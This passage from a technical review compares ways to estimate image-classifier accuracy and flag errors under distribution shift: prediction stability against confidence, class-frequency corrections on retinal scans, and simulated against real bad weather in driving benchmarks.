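| COTT (compares predicted labels with the original label distribution) | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 7.8 | 4.9 |

The first three methods use only the classifier's own outputs, and all three do worse on natural shifts than on corruptions. FRAP does better on natural shifts, probably because of CLIP's own strengths. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, image-text models gained a great deal on other visual domains but nothing on corruptions. When FRAP used SigLIP, another image-text model, its errors were 7.7 on corruptions and 7.1 on natural shifts, so its advantage on natural shifts was much smaller than with CLIP.

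Much of FRAP's accuracy seems to come from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold, rather than from the outside model. When Li and colleagues replaced the outside model with random predictions, the average error over all their datasets rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly below the 8.4 points for thresholded confidence.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence. Models trained on unbalanced data are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones, so a single confidence threshold suits neither. The paper's tool, MOVAL, sets a separate correction for each predicted class. Across corrupted CIFAR pictures and photographs of skin lesions from seven other collections, separate thresholds reduced the average error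 of estimates from thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points. With a further rescaling of confidence, the error fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points.

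## Does a stable prediction say more than a confident one?

The scores in ODP-Bench rank whole models. An engineer may also want to know which individual predictions to trust, so that a radiologist or a factory inspector can check the rest. Every classifier already produces a confidence for each prediction without extra computation. A stability check needs another run for every altered copy, so it is worth running only if it catches errors that confidence misses.

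In October 2026, Kalita and Singh compared stability and confidence as guides to which predictions were right, in 201 evaluations on four datasets of small images. On clean images, confidence was on average the better guide for every type of network they tried, and combining it with stability barely helped. Adding stability did help on noisy images, where the networks were badly overconfident.

### The Decision Consistency Framework

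Their method, the Decision Consistency Framework, runs a classifier on each picture and on six mildly altered copies:

- a rotation of 2 degrees
- 10% more brightness
- 10% more contrast
- faint Gaussian noise
- a slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75

Write $\hat y$ and $c$ for the predicted class and the confidence on the original, and $\hat y_k$ and $c_k$ for the same two things on copy $k$. Label stability $S$ is the share of copies that keep the original class. Confidence deviation $D$ is the average change in confidence. The consistency score $C$ gives them equal weight:

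$$S = \frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_k = \hat y], \qquad D = \frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}|c - c_k|, \qquad C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12(1-D).$$

Suppose a model labels a picture "teapot" with confidence 0.90. It also labels five of six altered copies "teapot", with confidences of 0.88, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.84, but it labels the JPEG copy "vase" with confidence 0.60. Label stability is then 5/6, or 0.83, the confidence deviation is 0.073, and the consistency score is 0.88.

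Under this definition, if the model had called the JPEG copy a vase with confidence 0.90, the deviation would have been smaller and the consistency score would have risen to about 0.91, although a change of class with high confidence is surely no better than one with low confidence. Kalita and Singh tried three other versions of the deviation, two of which react to a change of class. The best version made the score slightly better at detecting errors, but confidence still detected them much better.

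The six alterations differ greatly in their effect on predictions, and the amount of pixel change is a poor guide to that effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as brightening did but flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening. Rankings of models by average consistency also depended on the choice of alterations. A ranking based on one alteration agreed only moderately with the ranking based on all six (Kendall's $\tau$ averaged 0.44).

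### What a flip requires

Before a classifier produces probabilities, it gives every class a raw score. Let $z_j$ be the score of class $j$, and let $\gamma$ be the gap between the winning class $\hat y$ and the runner-up. An alteration changes the score of each class $j$ by some amount $\Delta_j$. The prediction flips if another class draws level or moves ahead, which means that for some $j$

$$z_j + \Delta_j \ \ge\ z_{\hat y} + \Delta_{\hat y}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y} \ \ge\ z_{\hat y} - z_j .$$

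The right-hand side of the second form is at least $\gamma$, because no class is closer to the winner than the runner-up. The left-hand side is at most $|\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat y}|$. For any two numbers, the sum of their sizes is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, and including the changes in the other classes can only make that root larger. A flip therefore requires

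$$\gamma \ \le\ \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert, \qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \Delta_j^2}.$$

Kalita and Singh call $\Delta$ the displacement.

A model might score a picture 5 for "teapot", 3 for "vase" and 1 for "jug", so the gap between the top two is 2. An alteration that lowers "teapot" by 0.6 and raises "vase" by 0.8 has a displacement of size 1. This can shrink the gap by at most $\sqrt2 \times 1$, or about 1.41, so the prediction can't flip, and "teapot" still leads by 4.4 to 3.8. If the alteration lowers "teapot" by 1.2 and raises "vase" by 1.2, the size is about 1.70, the gap can shrink by up to 2.4, and "vase" wins by 4.2 to 3.8. Raising both scores by 1.2 gives a displacement of the same size but no flip, so a large displacement makes a flip possible but not certain.

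The inequality also lets an engineer predict stability for a new picture without altering it. The engineer alters a batch of unlabelled pictures, records $\sqrt2$ times the largest displacement for each, and takes roughly the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold. A new picture gets a certificate if its gap exceeds the threshold. If the picture comes from the same source as the batch, the chance that it gets a certificate and its prediction then flips is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the worst observed rate was 0.3%. The certificate covered 63.5% of pictures for transformers on STL-10, a set of pictures 96 pixels wide, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. After corruption, it covered fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

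The gap $\gamma$ comes from the original output, so an altered copy can supply new information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh turn this into a condition under which stability is redundant. Let $Z$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If, among pictures with the same original scores $z$, the displacements are independent of $Z$, then

$$P(Z=1 \mid z, S, D) = P(Z=1 \mid z).$$

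Stability can help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones with the same scores only if blur and noise tend to change their scores differently. For example, a model might give scores of 5, 3 and 1 both to a picture of a teapot and to a picture of a vase that it mistakes for a teapot. If blur and noise tend to move both sets of scores by the same amounts, both predictions are equally likely to flip, so a flip doesn't help show which one is wrong.

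The condition compares stability with the best possible use of all the original scores. Confidence is one number computed from those scores, and it may not be the best one. So even where the condition holds, only an experiment can show whether confidence beats stability.

### Clean pictures

Kalita and Singh use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well a score detects errors. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

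The largest group of runs used four convolutional networks with frozen weights, meaning that Kalita and Singh kept what the networks had learned from ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for each dataset. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876 and the consistency score 0.819. The difference of 0.057 has a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. The order was the same in the other groups:

| Networks | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
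|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 varied architectures | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles sharing one network | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Label stability does so badly partly because it is coarse. With six copies, it can take only seven values, and most predictions share the highest one. On STL-10, the frozen convolutional networks kept nearly 98% of their predictions, which implies that at least 85% of the pictures had a perfect score. Confidence can still rank those pictures, even though their label stability is identical.

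Kalita and Singh also tested whether label stability, though a weaker score, was worth combining with the better ones. Adding it to a statistical model that already used confidence and the gap changed the model's AUROC by 0.001. Label stability was also poor at identifying errors among predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, with an AUROC of 0.508 compared with 0.773 for the gap. Measuring stability took 8 to 15 times the computing time.

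To find out why, they sorted the pictures in each run into ten groups by the size of the gap and tested whether wrong predictions moved further than right ones within each group. Displacement separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.515, close to chance, and its AUROC was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Right and wrong predictions with similar gaps moved about equally far. Most predictions that flipped had started with a small gap, which was already visible in the original output.

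Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. They argued that a correct prediction should survive natural changes to an image better than a wrong one. They used five alterations: a mirror flip, horizontal blur, greyscale, higher contrast and a change of gamma, which affects brightness. On STL-10, the simple difference between the outputs for a picture and its mirror image had an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.807 for confidence. The other four did worse than confidence, and greyscale reached only 0.708.

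Their larger gain came from a small neural network that they trained to recognise errors. It reached 0.813 with only the original scores and 0.846 with the scores from all the altered copies. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 0.866 to 0.875. These results are hard to reconcile with strict redundancy, since the altered copies clearly added information beyond the highest original scores.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Bahat and Shakhnarovich gave their detector the top class scores from every copy, while label stability and confidence deviation reduce six copies to two numbers. Kalita and Singh found a similar benefit when they averaged the outputs over mirrored and slightly shifted copies instead of measuring disagreement. For the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the confidence of that average had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence.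 Averaging brought no gain for the 13 varied architectures. Altered copies can therefore help find errors on clean pictures, but counting how often the answer changes seems a poor way to use them.

### Noisy pictures

Stability has a better chance of outperforming confidence on corrupted images, because corruption can make a model confident for bad reasons. Kalita and Singh ran the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five strengths. Across all the corruptions, the consistency score still did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835. It scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the gap on the four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower on blur.

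Confidence was also most misleading on noisy pictures, where its average exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Across the 19 corruptions, adding stability to confidence helped more when this excess was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Blur was the most useful alteration for noisy pictures, and stability under blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes under blur was probably produced by the noise. Two noisy pictures can have the same scores, one because of the object and the other because of the noise, but blurring changes those scores differently, so the redundancy condition fails for noisy pictures.

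Using this in practice is harder. Kalita and Singh trained a statistical model to detect errors from confidence and stability together, and varied the labelled pictures it learned from:

| Training pictures | Gain on noise from adding stability |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Every family of corruption except noise | +0.002 |
| Clean pictures only | +0.009 |

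The second row's training set also included corruptions other than noise. The combined model did 0.046 worse than confidence features alone when tested on blur, which was not in its training data. Kalita and Singh conclude that stability helps only under a shift that the developer has already observed and labelled.

On noisy pictures, the plain consistency score beat the gap without any training on labelled pictures. An engineer who can see that a camera produces noisy pictures could therefore rank predictions by stability under blur and ignore the trained combination. This requires knowing the kind of shift, which the engineer can often identify by looking at the pictures, without labels. However, Kalita and Singh identified blur as the best alteration only after seeing the results, and they tested artificial noise on pictures 32 pixels wide, so the advantage might be smaller on a real camera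 at night.

Kalita and Singh tried each alteration at five strengths, and on clean pictures the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest to 0.755 at the strongest. Consistency was also much better than confidence at separating ordinary pictures from ones that an attacker had altered to mislead the classifier, but an attacker who knew about the check could evade it.

### Thirteen models compared

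Kalita and Singh studied whole models, testing 13 architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXt. They asked whether a model's average consistency on clean pictures predicts its accuracy on corrupted ones. Clean accuracy alone predicted corrupted accuracy almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between consistency and corrupted accuracy was 0.08.

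The study of 150 classifiers lacked this control, but the case here is small and easy. With 13 models, the 95% interval around 0.08 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. Clean accuracy also ranks the models almost perfectly already, so a second measurement can add very little.

Consistency at first seemed to do better at predicting effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Kalita and Singh traced this correlation to one outlier, a ShuffleNetV2 whose final layer had not been trained long enough. When they removed it and refitted the line between clean and corrupted accuracy on a logit scale, the correlation fell to 0.19.

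An under-trained model can look very stable. In a separate test, Kalita and Singh stopped training a model's final layer after 50 steps. The model classified 79.3% of pictures correctly, but its average confidence was only 0.255, close to an even spread over ten classes. Confidence that low barely changes when the picture does, so the model's consistency score was 0.945, about the same as the fully trained version's.

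However, removing the odd model cannot fully explain the fall, because taking one model out of a fixed ranking of 13 cannot lower a rank correlation of 0.79 below about 0.47. Fitting a new line must also have reordered the remaining models, which suggests that effective robustness in this small group depends heavily on how one fits the line. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The experiment gives no good reason to think consistency predicts robustness, but it is too small to rule out a moderate link.

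Consistency was also worse than confidence for estimating accuracy without labels. Average thresholded confidence, which counts the predictions above a preset confidence, gave estimates that were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points on corrupted pictures. Using consistency instead of confidence raised that average error to 12.4 points.

### Stable errors on retinal scans

The clearest case of predictions that are stable but often wrong comes from OCTMNIST, a set of scans made by optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the retina. A model must sort each scan into one of four diagnoses: abnormal new blood vessels, swelling caused by diabetes, deposits called drusen, or normal. The four frozen convolutional networks were right on about 63% of the scans and kept more than 90% of their predictions under the six alterations.

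One of the six alterations, a rotation of 2 degrees, left every scan unchanged, apparently because the scans are so small. In an image 28 pixels wide, this rotation moves each pixel less than half a pixel's width horizontally or vertically, and rounding puts it back where it was. On the other five alterations, the networks kept about 91% of their predictions on average, so the pattern remains. With an error rate of 37% and an average flip rate of about 8%, at least 29% of the predictions on a typical altered copy must be wrong and unchanged.

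Kalita and Singh measure the mismatch by subtracting the average consistency score from accuracy. The result was −0.30 for the frozen ResNet-18, compared with −0.06 on CIFAR-10, so consistency exceeded accuracy in both cases.

The networks might have adapted badly to medical images, since they had learned their features from everyday photographs. If so, more training on scans should close the gap. Training the final layer for longer made no difference. Retraining the whole network helped, and training a ResNet-18 on scans alone helped less:

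| Network and training | Accuracy | Consistency score | Accuracy minus consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frozen | 0.629 | 0.930 | −0.301 |
| ResNet-18, frozen, longer training | 0.622 | 0.931 | −0.310 |
| ResNet-18, whole network retrained | 0.742 | 0.898 | −0.156 |
| ResNet-18, scans only | 0.753 | 0.959 | −0.206 |
| MobileNetV2, frozen | 0.651 | 0.932 | −0.281 |
| MobileNetV2, whole network retrained | 0.739 | 0.862 | −0.123 |

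Poor adaptation may contribute to the gap, but it can't be the main cause. The strongest evidence comes from the network trained only on scans, which had no photographic features to unlearn. It was the most accurate of the six and also the most stable, so many of its errors were stable too. Earlier in its training, when it was about as accurate as the frozen network, its gap was −0.331, compared with −0.308 for the frozen network. Retraining MobileNetV2 more than halved the gap, but nearly half of that improvement came from a drop in stability and the rest from better accuracy.

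The other explanation is that the diagnoses occur with different frequencies in the training and test scans. In the training set, 47.2% of scans are normal and only 8.0% show drusen, while each diagnosis makes up a quarter of the test set. *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (2024) reports a balance score of 0.84 for training and 1.00 for testing, where 1 means that all diagnoses are equally frequent. A model trained on such data learns to predict drusen less often. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

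If the training frequencies are known, one can correct for them. For each diagnosis, Kalita and Singh added to the raw score

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{test}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}},$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency of the diagnosis in each set. Suppose a model gives a scan a 75% chance of being normal and a 25% chance of showing drusen. The correction multiplies the odds of drusen against normal by 0.472/0.080, or 5.9, so the chance of drusen becomes about 66% and the prediction changes.

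Across 33 runs, this correction narrowed the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and the share of drusen scans the models recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The correction used the true test frequencies, which an engineer with unlabelled scans would not have. When Kalita and Singh estimated the frequencies from the models' own outputs, the gap narrowed by only about 15%, to −0.224.

They also produced the problem deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and testing on all ten classes equally. The network recognised only 9% of birds and cats, down from 77%, but 82% of its predictions for them still stayed the same when the input changed. The gap widened from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting the class frequencies narrowed it to −0.083. This is good evidence that rare classes alone can produce stable errors.

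More than half of the gap on the scans remains unexplained. The gap nearly vanished for the two retrained networks on a validation set with the same class frequencies as the training set, which again seems to point to class frequencies. But that validation set may also have been easier because many of its patients may appear in the training set. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), who built OCTMNIST, made the validation set from a tenth of the source's training scans, which number about 23 per patient, and *MedMNIST v2* does not mention keeping patients separate. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) found no overlap between the training and test patients in the third version of the source data, so some of the remaining gap could come from unfamiliar patients in the test set.

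Confidence was also misleading on the scans, but less so than stability. It detected errors with an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.693 for the consistency score. Neither figure is strong evidence of how a clinical system would perform, because Yang and colleagues had shrunk the scans from several hundred pixels across to 28 by 28 pixels.

### Errors that a mild alteration corrects

Some errors on full-size photographs are fragile in the way a stability check assumes. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The ordinary network was wrong and the adversarially trained one right on 2,140 of them, or 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to natural jammers, fine details in an unaltered photograph that push the ordinary network towards the wrong class.

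To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail from the jammed pictures with a filter, and the ordinary network then got 31.8% of them right. Since it had been wrong on all of them, any change to its answers could only raise its accuracy. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for pictures that both networks got wrong, so it is unclear whether jammed errors are unusually easy to undo. The detail misleads the network only in its original setting. When the researchers transplanted it into other photographs, the network gave the jammed picture's wrong label only 0.17% of the time.

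The same filter did far more harm on the 33,071 pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network's accuracy on them fell to 85.1%, which means about 4,900 new errors, compared with about 680 jammed errors corrected. Before filtering, 94% of the ordinary network's predictions on these two groups combined were right. Among the predictions that flipped, between 70% and 88% had been right. A flip is therefore some reason to doubt a prediction, but rejecting every prediction that flipped would mostly discard correct answers.

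On another 5,002 pictures, the ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one was wrong. These pictures make a stability check look even less reliable, because the right answers were very fragile, and a stronger filter changed 76% of them. Confidence separates the fragile correct answers from the jammed errors better. The ordinary network's average confidence was 0.66 on the fragile correct answers and 0.52 on the jammed errors. Zhang and colleagues describe jammed errors as often highly confident, which may be true of individual pictures but not of the average.

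Cropping the pictures instead of filtering them would not remove the problem either. After Zhang and colleagues trimmed 2% from the edges, 738 pictures left the jammed group and 873 new ones entered it. A picture can also leave the group because the adversarially trained network starts getting it wrong. Since cropping makes other pictures fail, an engineer who sees a small crop fix one error might wrongly conclude that cropping makes the model more accurate.

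### Other hospitals and cameras

Kalita and Singh did not test on pictures from a new hospital, country or camera. The closest they came to a natural shift was changing the class frequencies in the retinal scans. Their pictures were 28 to 150 pixels wide before resizing, and all their corruption tests used CIFAR-10. To check that the alterations preserve the label, they used a vision-language model on a sample of 420 pictures. It gave every picture its original class, but the sample left out the retinal scans, where a small change could matter most.

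Confidence has held up well in a broader comparison that did include natural shifts. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested error detectors on corrupted pictures, tissue images from other hospitals and wildlife-camera pictures, and found plain confidence the best method overall. The other methods included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and measures how the outputs vary. This is a kind of stability test, but it changes the network rather than the picture, so it gives only indirect evidence about altered pictures.

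The medical benchmark *FailCatcher* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's outputs vary across randomly altered copies of an image. It used scans and skin photographs from outside centres as well as the original test sets. Kalita and Singh report that no single score was best in all its settings. Confidence may therefore not be the best score at some hospitals, and an engineer would need labelled cases from a new hospital to check.

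Where confidence falls short on natural shifts, a score that needs no altered copies may be a better remedy. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that many scores based on a network's internal features also become redundant once one knows the confidence, but one kind still added information. It measures how typical a picture is of its predicted class in the part of those features that the usual separation between classes does not capture. Combining it with confidence matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests under shift, with the largest gains on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

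## Simulated and real bad weather in driving scenes

In most of the comparisons so far, the synthetic change had little to do with the real one. Taori and colleagues, for example, compared robustness to simulated fog with accuracy on photographs taken inside people's homes. Street scenes allow a fairer test, because researchers can test the same models on clear pictures with simulated snow added and on pictures taken in real snow.

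Two large studies have compared how models perform in simulated and real bad weather, one with networks that label street photographs and one with models that answer questions about driving videos. In both, the models' ranking in simulated weather roughly matched their ranking in real weather. However, simulated results were poor predictors for some individual weather conditions and some pairs of models, and in the video study, accuracy on clear footage predicted real-weather performance just as well.

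Both studies measure how accurate a model is when its input changes, which is related to stability but different from it. A model can change many of its answers and keep the same accuracy if it corrects as many errors as it introduces.

### How to score a labelled street scene

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation. A segmentation model gives every pixel of a picture a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky. Counting correct pixels would mostly reward a model for getting the road and the sky right, so researchers usually score each class separately. The intersection over union (IoU) of class $c$ is

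$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c},$$

where $TP_c$ counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, $FP_c$ those that it wrongly gives to the class, and $FN_c$ those that it misses. The mean IoU is the average over all classes.

Suppose a picture has 1,000 road pixels, and a model labels 900 pixels "road", 800 of them correctly. The intersection is 800 and the union is 1,100, so the road IoU is 0.73. The picture also has 100 bicycle pixels, and the model labels 60 pixels "bicycle", 40 of them correctly, so the bicycle IoU is 40/120, or 0.33. The mean over the two classes gives small objects as much weight as large surfaces, so it is only 0.53, even though the model labeled 840 of the 1,100 pixels correctly.

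All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street pictures taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Agnihotri and colleagues applied the 15 standard corruptions to the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures, all at strength 3 of 5. For real bad weather, they used ACDC, which has the same 19 classes.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected the pictures in *ACDC* by driving around Switzerland with a GoPro camera and keeping only the stretches with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness, one condition at a time. That gave 4,006 pictures, about 1,000 for each condition. They drove each route again in clear daylight and matched the two recordings by GPS. Annotators used the clear picture and the original video to label things that fog or darkness had made unrecognisable, and each picture took them 3.3 hours on average.

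### Fifteen corruptions against real fog, night, rain and snow

Across the models, the average mean IoU over the 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with mean IoU on ACDC. Single conditions varied far more. The intervals below are rough ones that treat the 26 combinations of architecture and backbone listed for Cityscapes as independent:

| Simulated | Real | Pearson's $r$ | Rough 95% interval |
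|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.759 means that in about 77% of pairs of models, the one that does better on the corruptions also does better on ACDC. For simulated and real fog, the figure is about 61%, which is not much above the 50% expected by chance.

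The brightness result is less surprising than it looks, because the standard brightness corruption only makes pictures lighter. This row therefore compares models on overlit daytime streets with the same models in the dark, which is weak evidence about whether a proper simulation of night would work.

The frost corruption overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost on the street scene. It looks nothing like fog, yet models' scores on it predicted their results in real fog better than their scores on simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect the model similarly. Another possibility is that frost is a harsher test. Harsher corruptions spread the models' scores out, so small chance differences affect their ranking less. Consistent with this, models' scores on their worst corruption correlated slightly better with their ACDC results than their average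 scores did. But the intervals for frost and fog overlap a good deal, so the difference could be chance.

Judging a simulation by eye can be misleading. Agnihotri and colleagues note that simulated snow looks different from real snow to a person, but it had the highest correlation of all.

### Whether the corruptions are a reliable proxy

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, though not for every condition, and that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to collect real images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy.

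The average correlation supports a modest version of the claim. Someone choosing among very different networks without pictures of bad weather would probably do better using the corruption tests than choosing at random. But they could also use the networks' ordinary scores on clear Cityscapes pictures, and the study doesn't compare the two methods. Differences in ordinary accuracy could therefore explain much of the 0.759 correlation. When Taori and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy among ImageNet models, they found little remaining link between performance on corrupted images and performance on new photographs.

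Corruption tests may add information beyond clear-weather performance. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, performance on clean pictures was only moderately linked to performance on the worst corruption, and networks with transformer-based backbones did much better on that corruption than those with older convolutional ones. However, a gap between older and newer designs could also inflate the correlation, as a gap between groups may have done among the 150 classifiers.

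ACDC itself contains a clear case in which ordinary performance misleads. HRNet, a strong network for its time, had a mean IoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes. An older network, DeepLabv2, had 65.1% on the Cityscapes validation set, according to the supplement by Sakaridis and colleagues. On ACDC the older network did better:

| Network trained on Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
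| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet had fitted Cityscapes too closely. When they trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so it was able to learn both. A robustness test ought to catch a failure like HRNet's before deployment. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test HRNet, so nobody knows whether the corruptions would have caught it.

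Testing at a single strength is a further limit, because the ranking of models can change with the strength. Agnihotri and colleagues chose strength 3 because earlier work had found strength 1 too weak and strength 5 too strong, and they list other strengths as future work. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) tested six segmentation networks on Cityscapes pictures with rain added at known rates. ESPNet was among the best three in clear weather, but in a simulated storm of 200 millimetres an hour it lost 85% of its score and came last.

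ACDC differs from Cityscapes in country and camera as well as weather, so the drop in a model's score from Cityscapes to ACDC mixes the effects of all three. Only the bad-weather pictures have labels, so models can't be scored on the same Swiss streets in sunshine to separate the effect of weather from the other two.

### Video models in simulated and real conditions

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 23 current models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have between 0.8 and 125 billion parameters. Each video has three questions, ranging from basic ones, such as whether the car stopped for a red light, to harder ones, such as how many vehicles were queuing on the left.

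The simulated part of the benchmark includes clips from a collection of road-accident videos with added rain, snow, darkness or fog, with about 750 clips for each condition. It also includes everyday videos with other alterations, such as blur and dirty glass, but the benchmark has no real counterparts for these. The real part contains 572 driving videos: 190 in rain, 109 in snow, 153 at night, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions.

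He and colleagues emphasise the cases in which two models change places. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four simulated driving conditions, by 3.4 to 7.0 points, and lost to it in all four real ones, by 5.2 to 7.4 points. InternVL3.5-38B did the same against the same rival, as did two smaller models, MiniCPM-V 4.5-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B. These averages, in per cent, come from the paper's tables:

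| Model | Clear clips | Same clips, simulated weather | Real bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 78.6 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 76.2 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 75.5 | 66.1 | 79.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5-8B | 71.3 | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 69.4 | 61.4 | 76.0 |

Gemma's reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall gap is 6.3 points. The real part has 1,716 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 points if the answers are independent.

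However, the first column shows that Gemma was already 3.1 points ahead on the clear clips. Its lead grew to 5.7 points in simulated weather, but on real footage it trailed by 6.3. Most of the swing therefore lies between the accident clips and the real driving videos, with or without simulated weather. He and colleagues caution that the two parts have different scenes and questions, and they attribute the reversal to a broader shift than weather alone. The Cosmos models may be better at ordinary driving footage. The benchmark has no clear-weather videos from the real sources, so it can't measure how much real rain hurts any model's performance.

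### The ranking of all 23 models

Simulated weather was a fairly good guide to the models' overall order, despite a few striking exceptions. Across the 23 models, the average score in the four simulated driving conditions has a rank correlation of 0.87 with overall accuracy on the real videos. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 39 (15%) change places between the two rankings. Only about ten of those 39 pairs differ by three points or more in both settings, and nine of the 39 include one of the two Cosmos models.

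The rank correlation between simulated and real accuracy was also fairly high for each condition, at 0.81 for rain, 0.84 for snow, 0.80 for night and 0.86 for fog. These correlations varied much less between conditions than those for segmentation, where fog reached only 0.349. This is probably because the video models differ so much in quality, with accuracy in simulated driving ranging from about 49% to 77%. Matching the simulated condition to the real one hardly mattered. Accuracy in simulated fog had a correlation of 0.83 with real accuracy at night, slightly higher than the 0.80 for simulated night.

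Accuracy on the clear accident videos predicted accuracy in real bad weather as well as accuracy under simulated weather did. Both have a rank correlation of 0.87 with real bad-weather accuracy, where clear accuracy is calculated by adding each model's reported loss in accuracy back to its simulated score. After controlling for clear accuracy, simulated accuracy has a partial rank correlation of about 0.2 with real accuracy. With only 23 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the simulation may still make a moderate contribution.

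The benchmark's closest measure of stability is how much accuracy a model loses when a clear clip is altered and the questions and options stay the same. The models with the smallest losses did not do best on the real videos. The rank correlation between a small loss and high real accuracy was about −0.3, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.15. VITA-1.5 lost only 6.7 points in simulated driving, the second-smallest loss, but ranked 21st of the 23 models in real conditions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 9.1 points and ranked first.

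That comparison is somewhat biased against stability, because a weak model has fewer right answers to lose. The share of clear accuracy each model kept is a better measure, and its rank correlation with real accuracy was about 0.5. But better models also kept a larger share. After controlling for clear accuracy, the correlation was about −0.2, which is too close to zero to mean much with so few models. Flip rates might predict real accuracy better, since they also count changes from one wrong answer to another, but He and colleagues do not report them.

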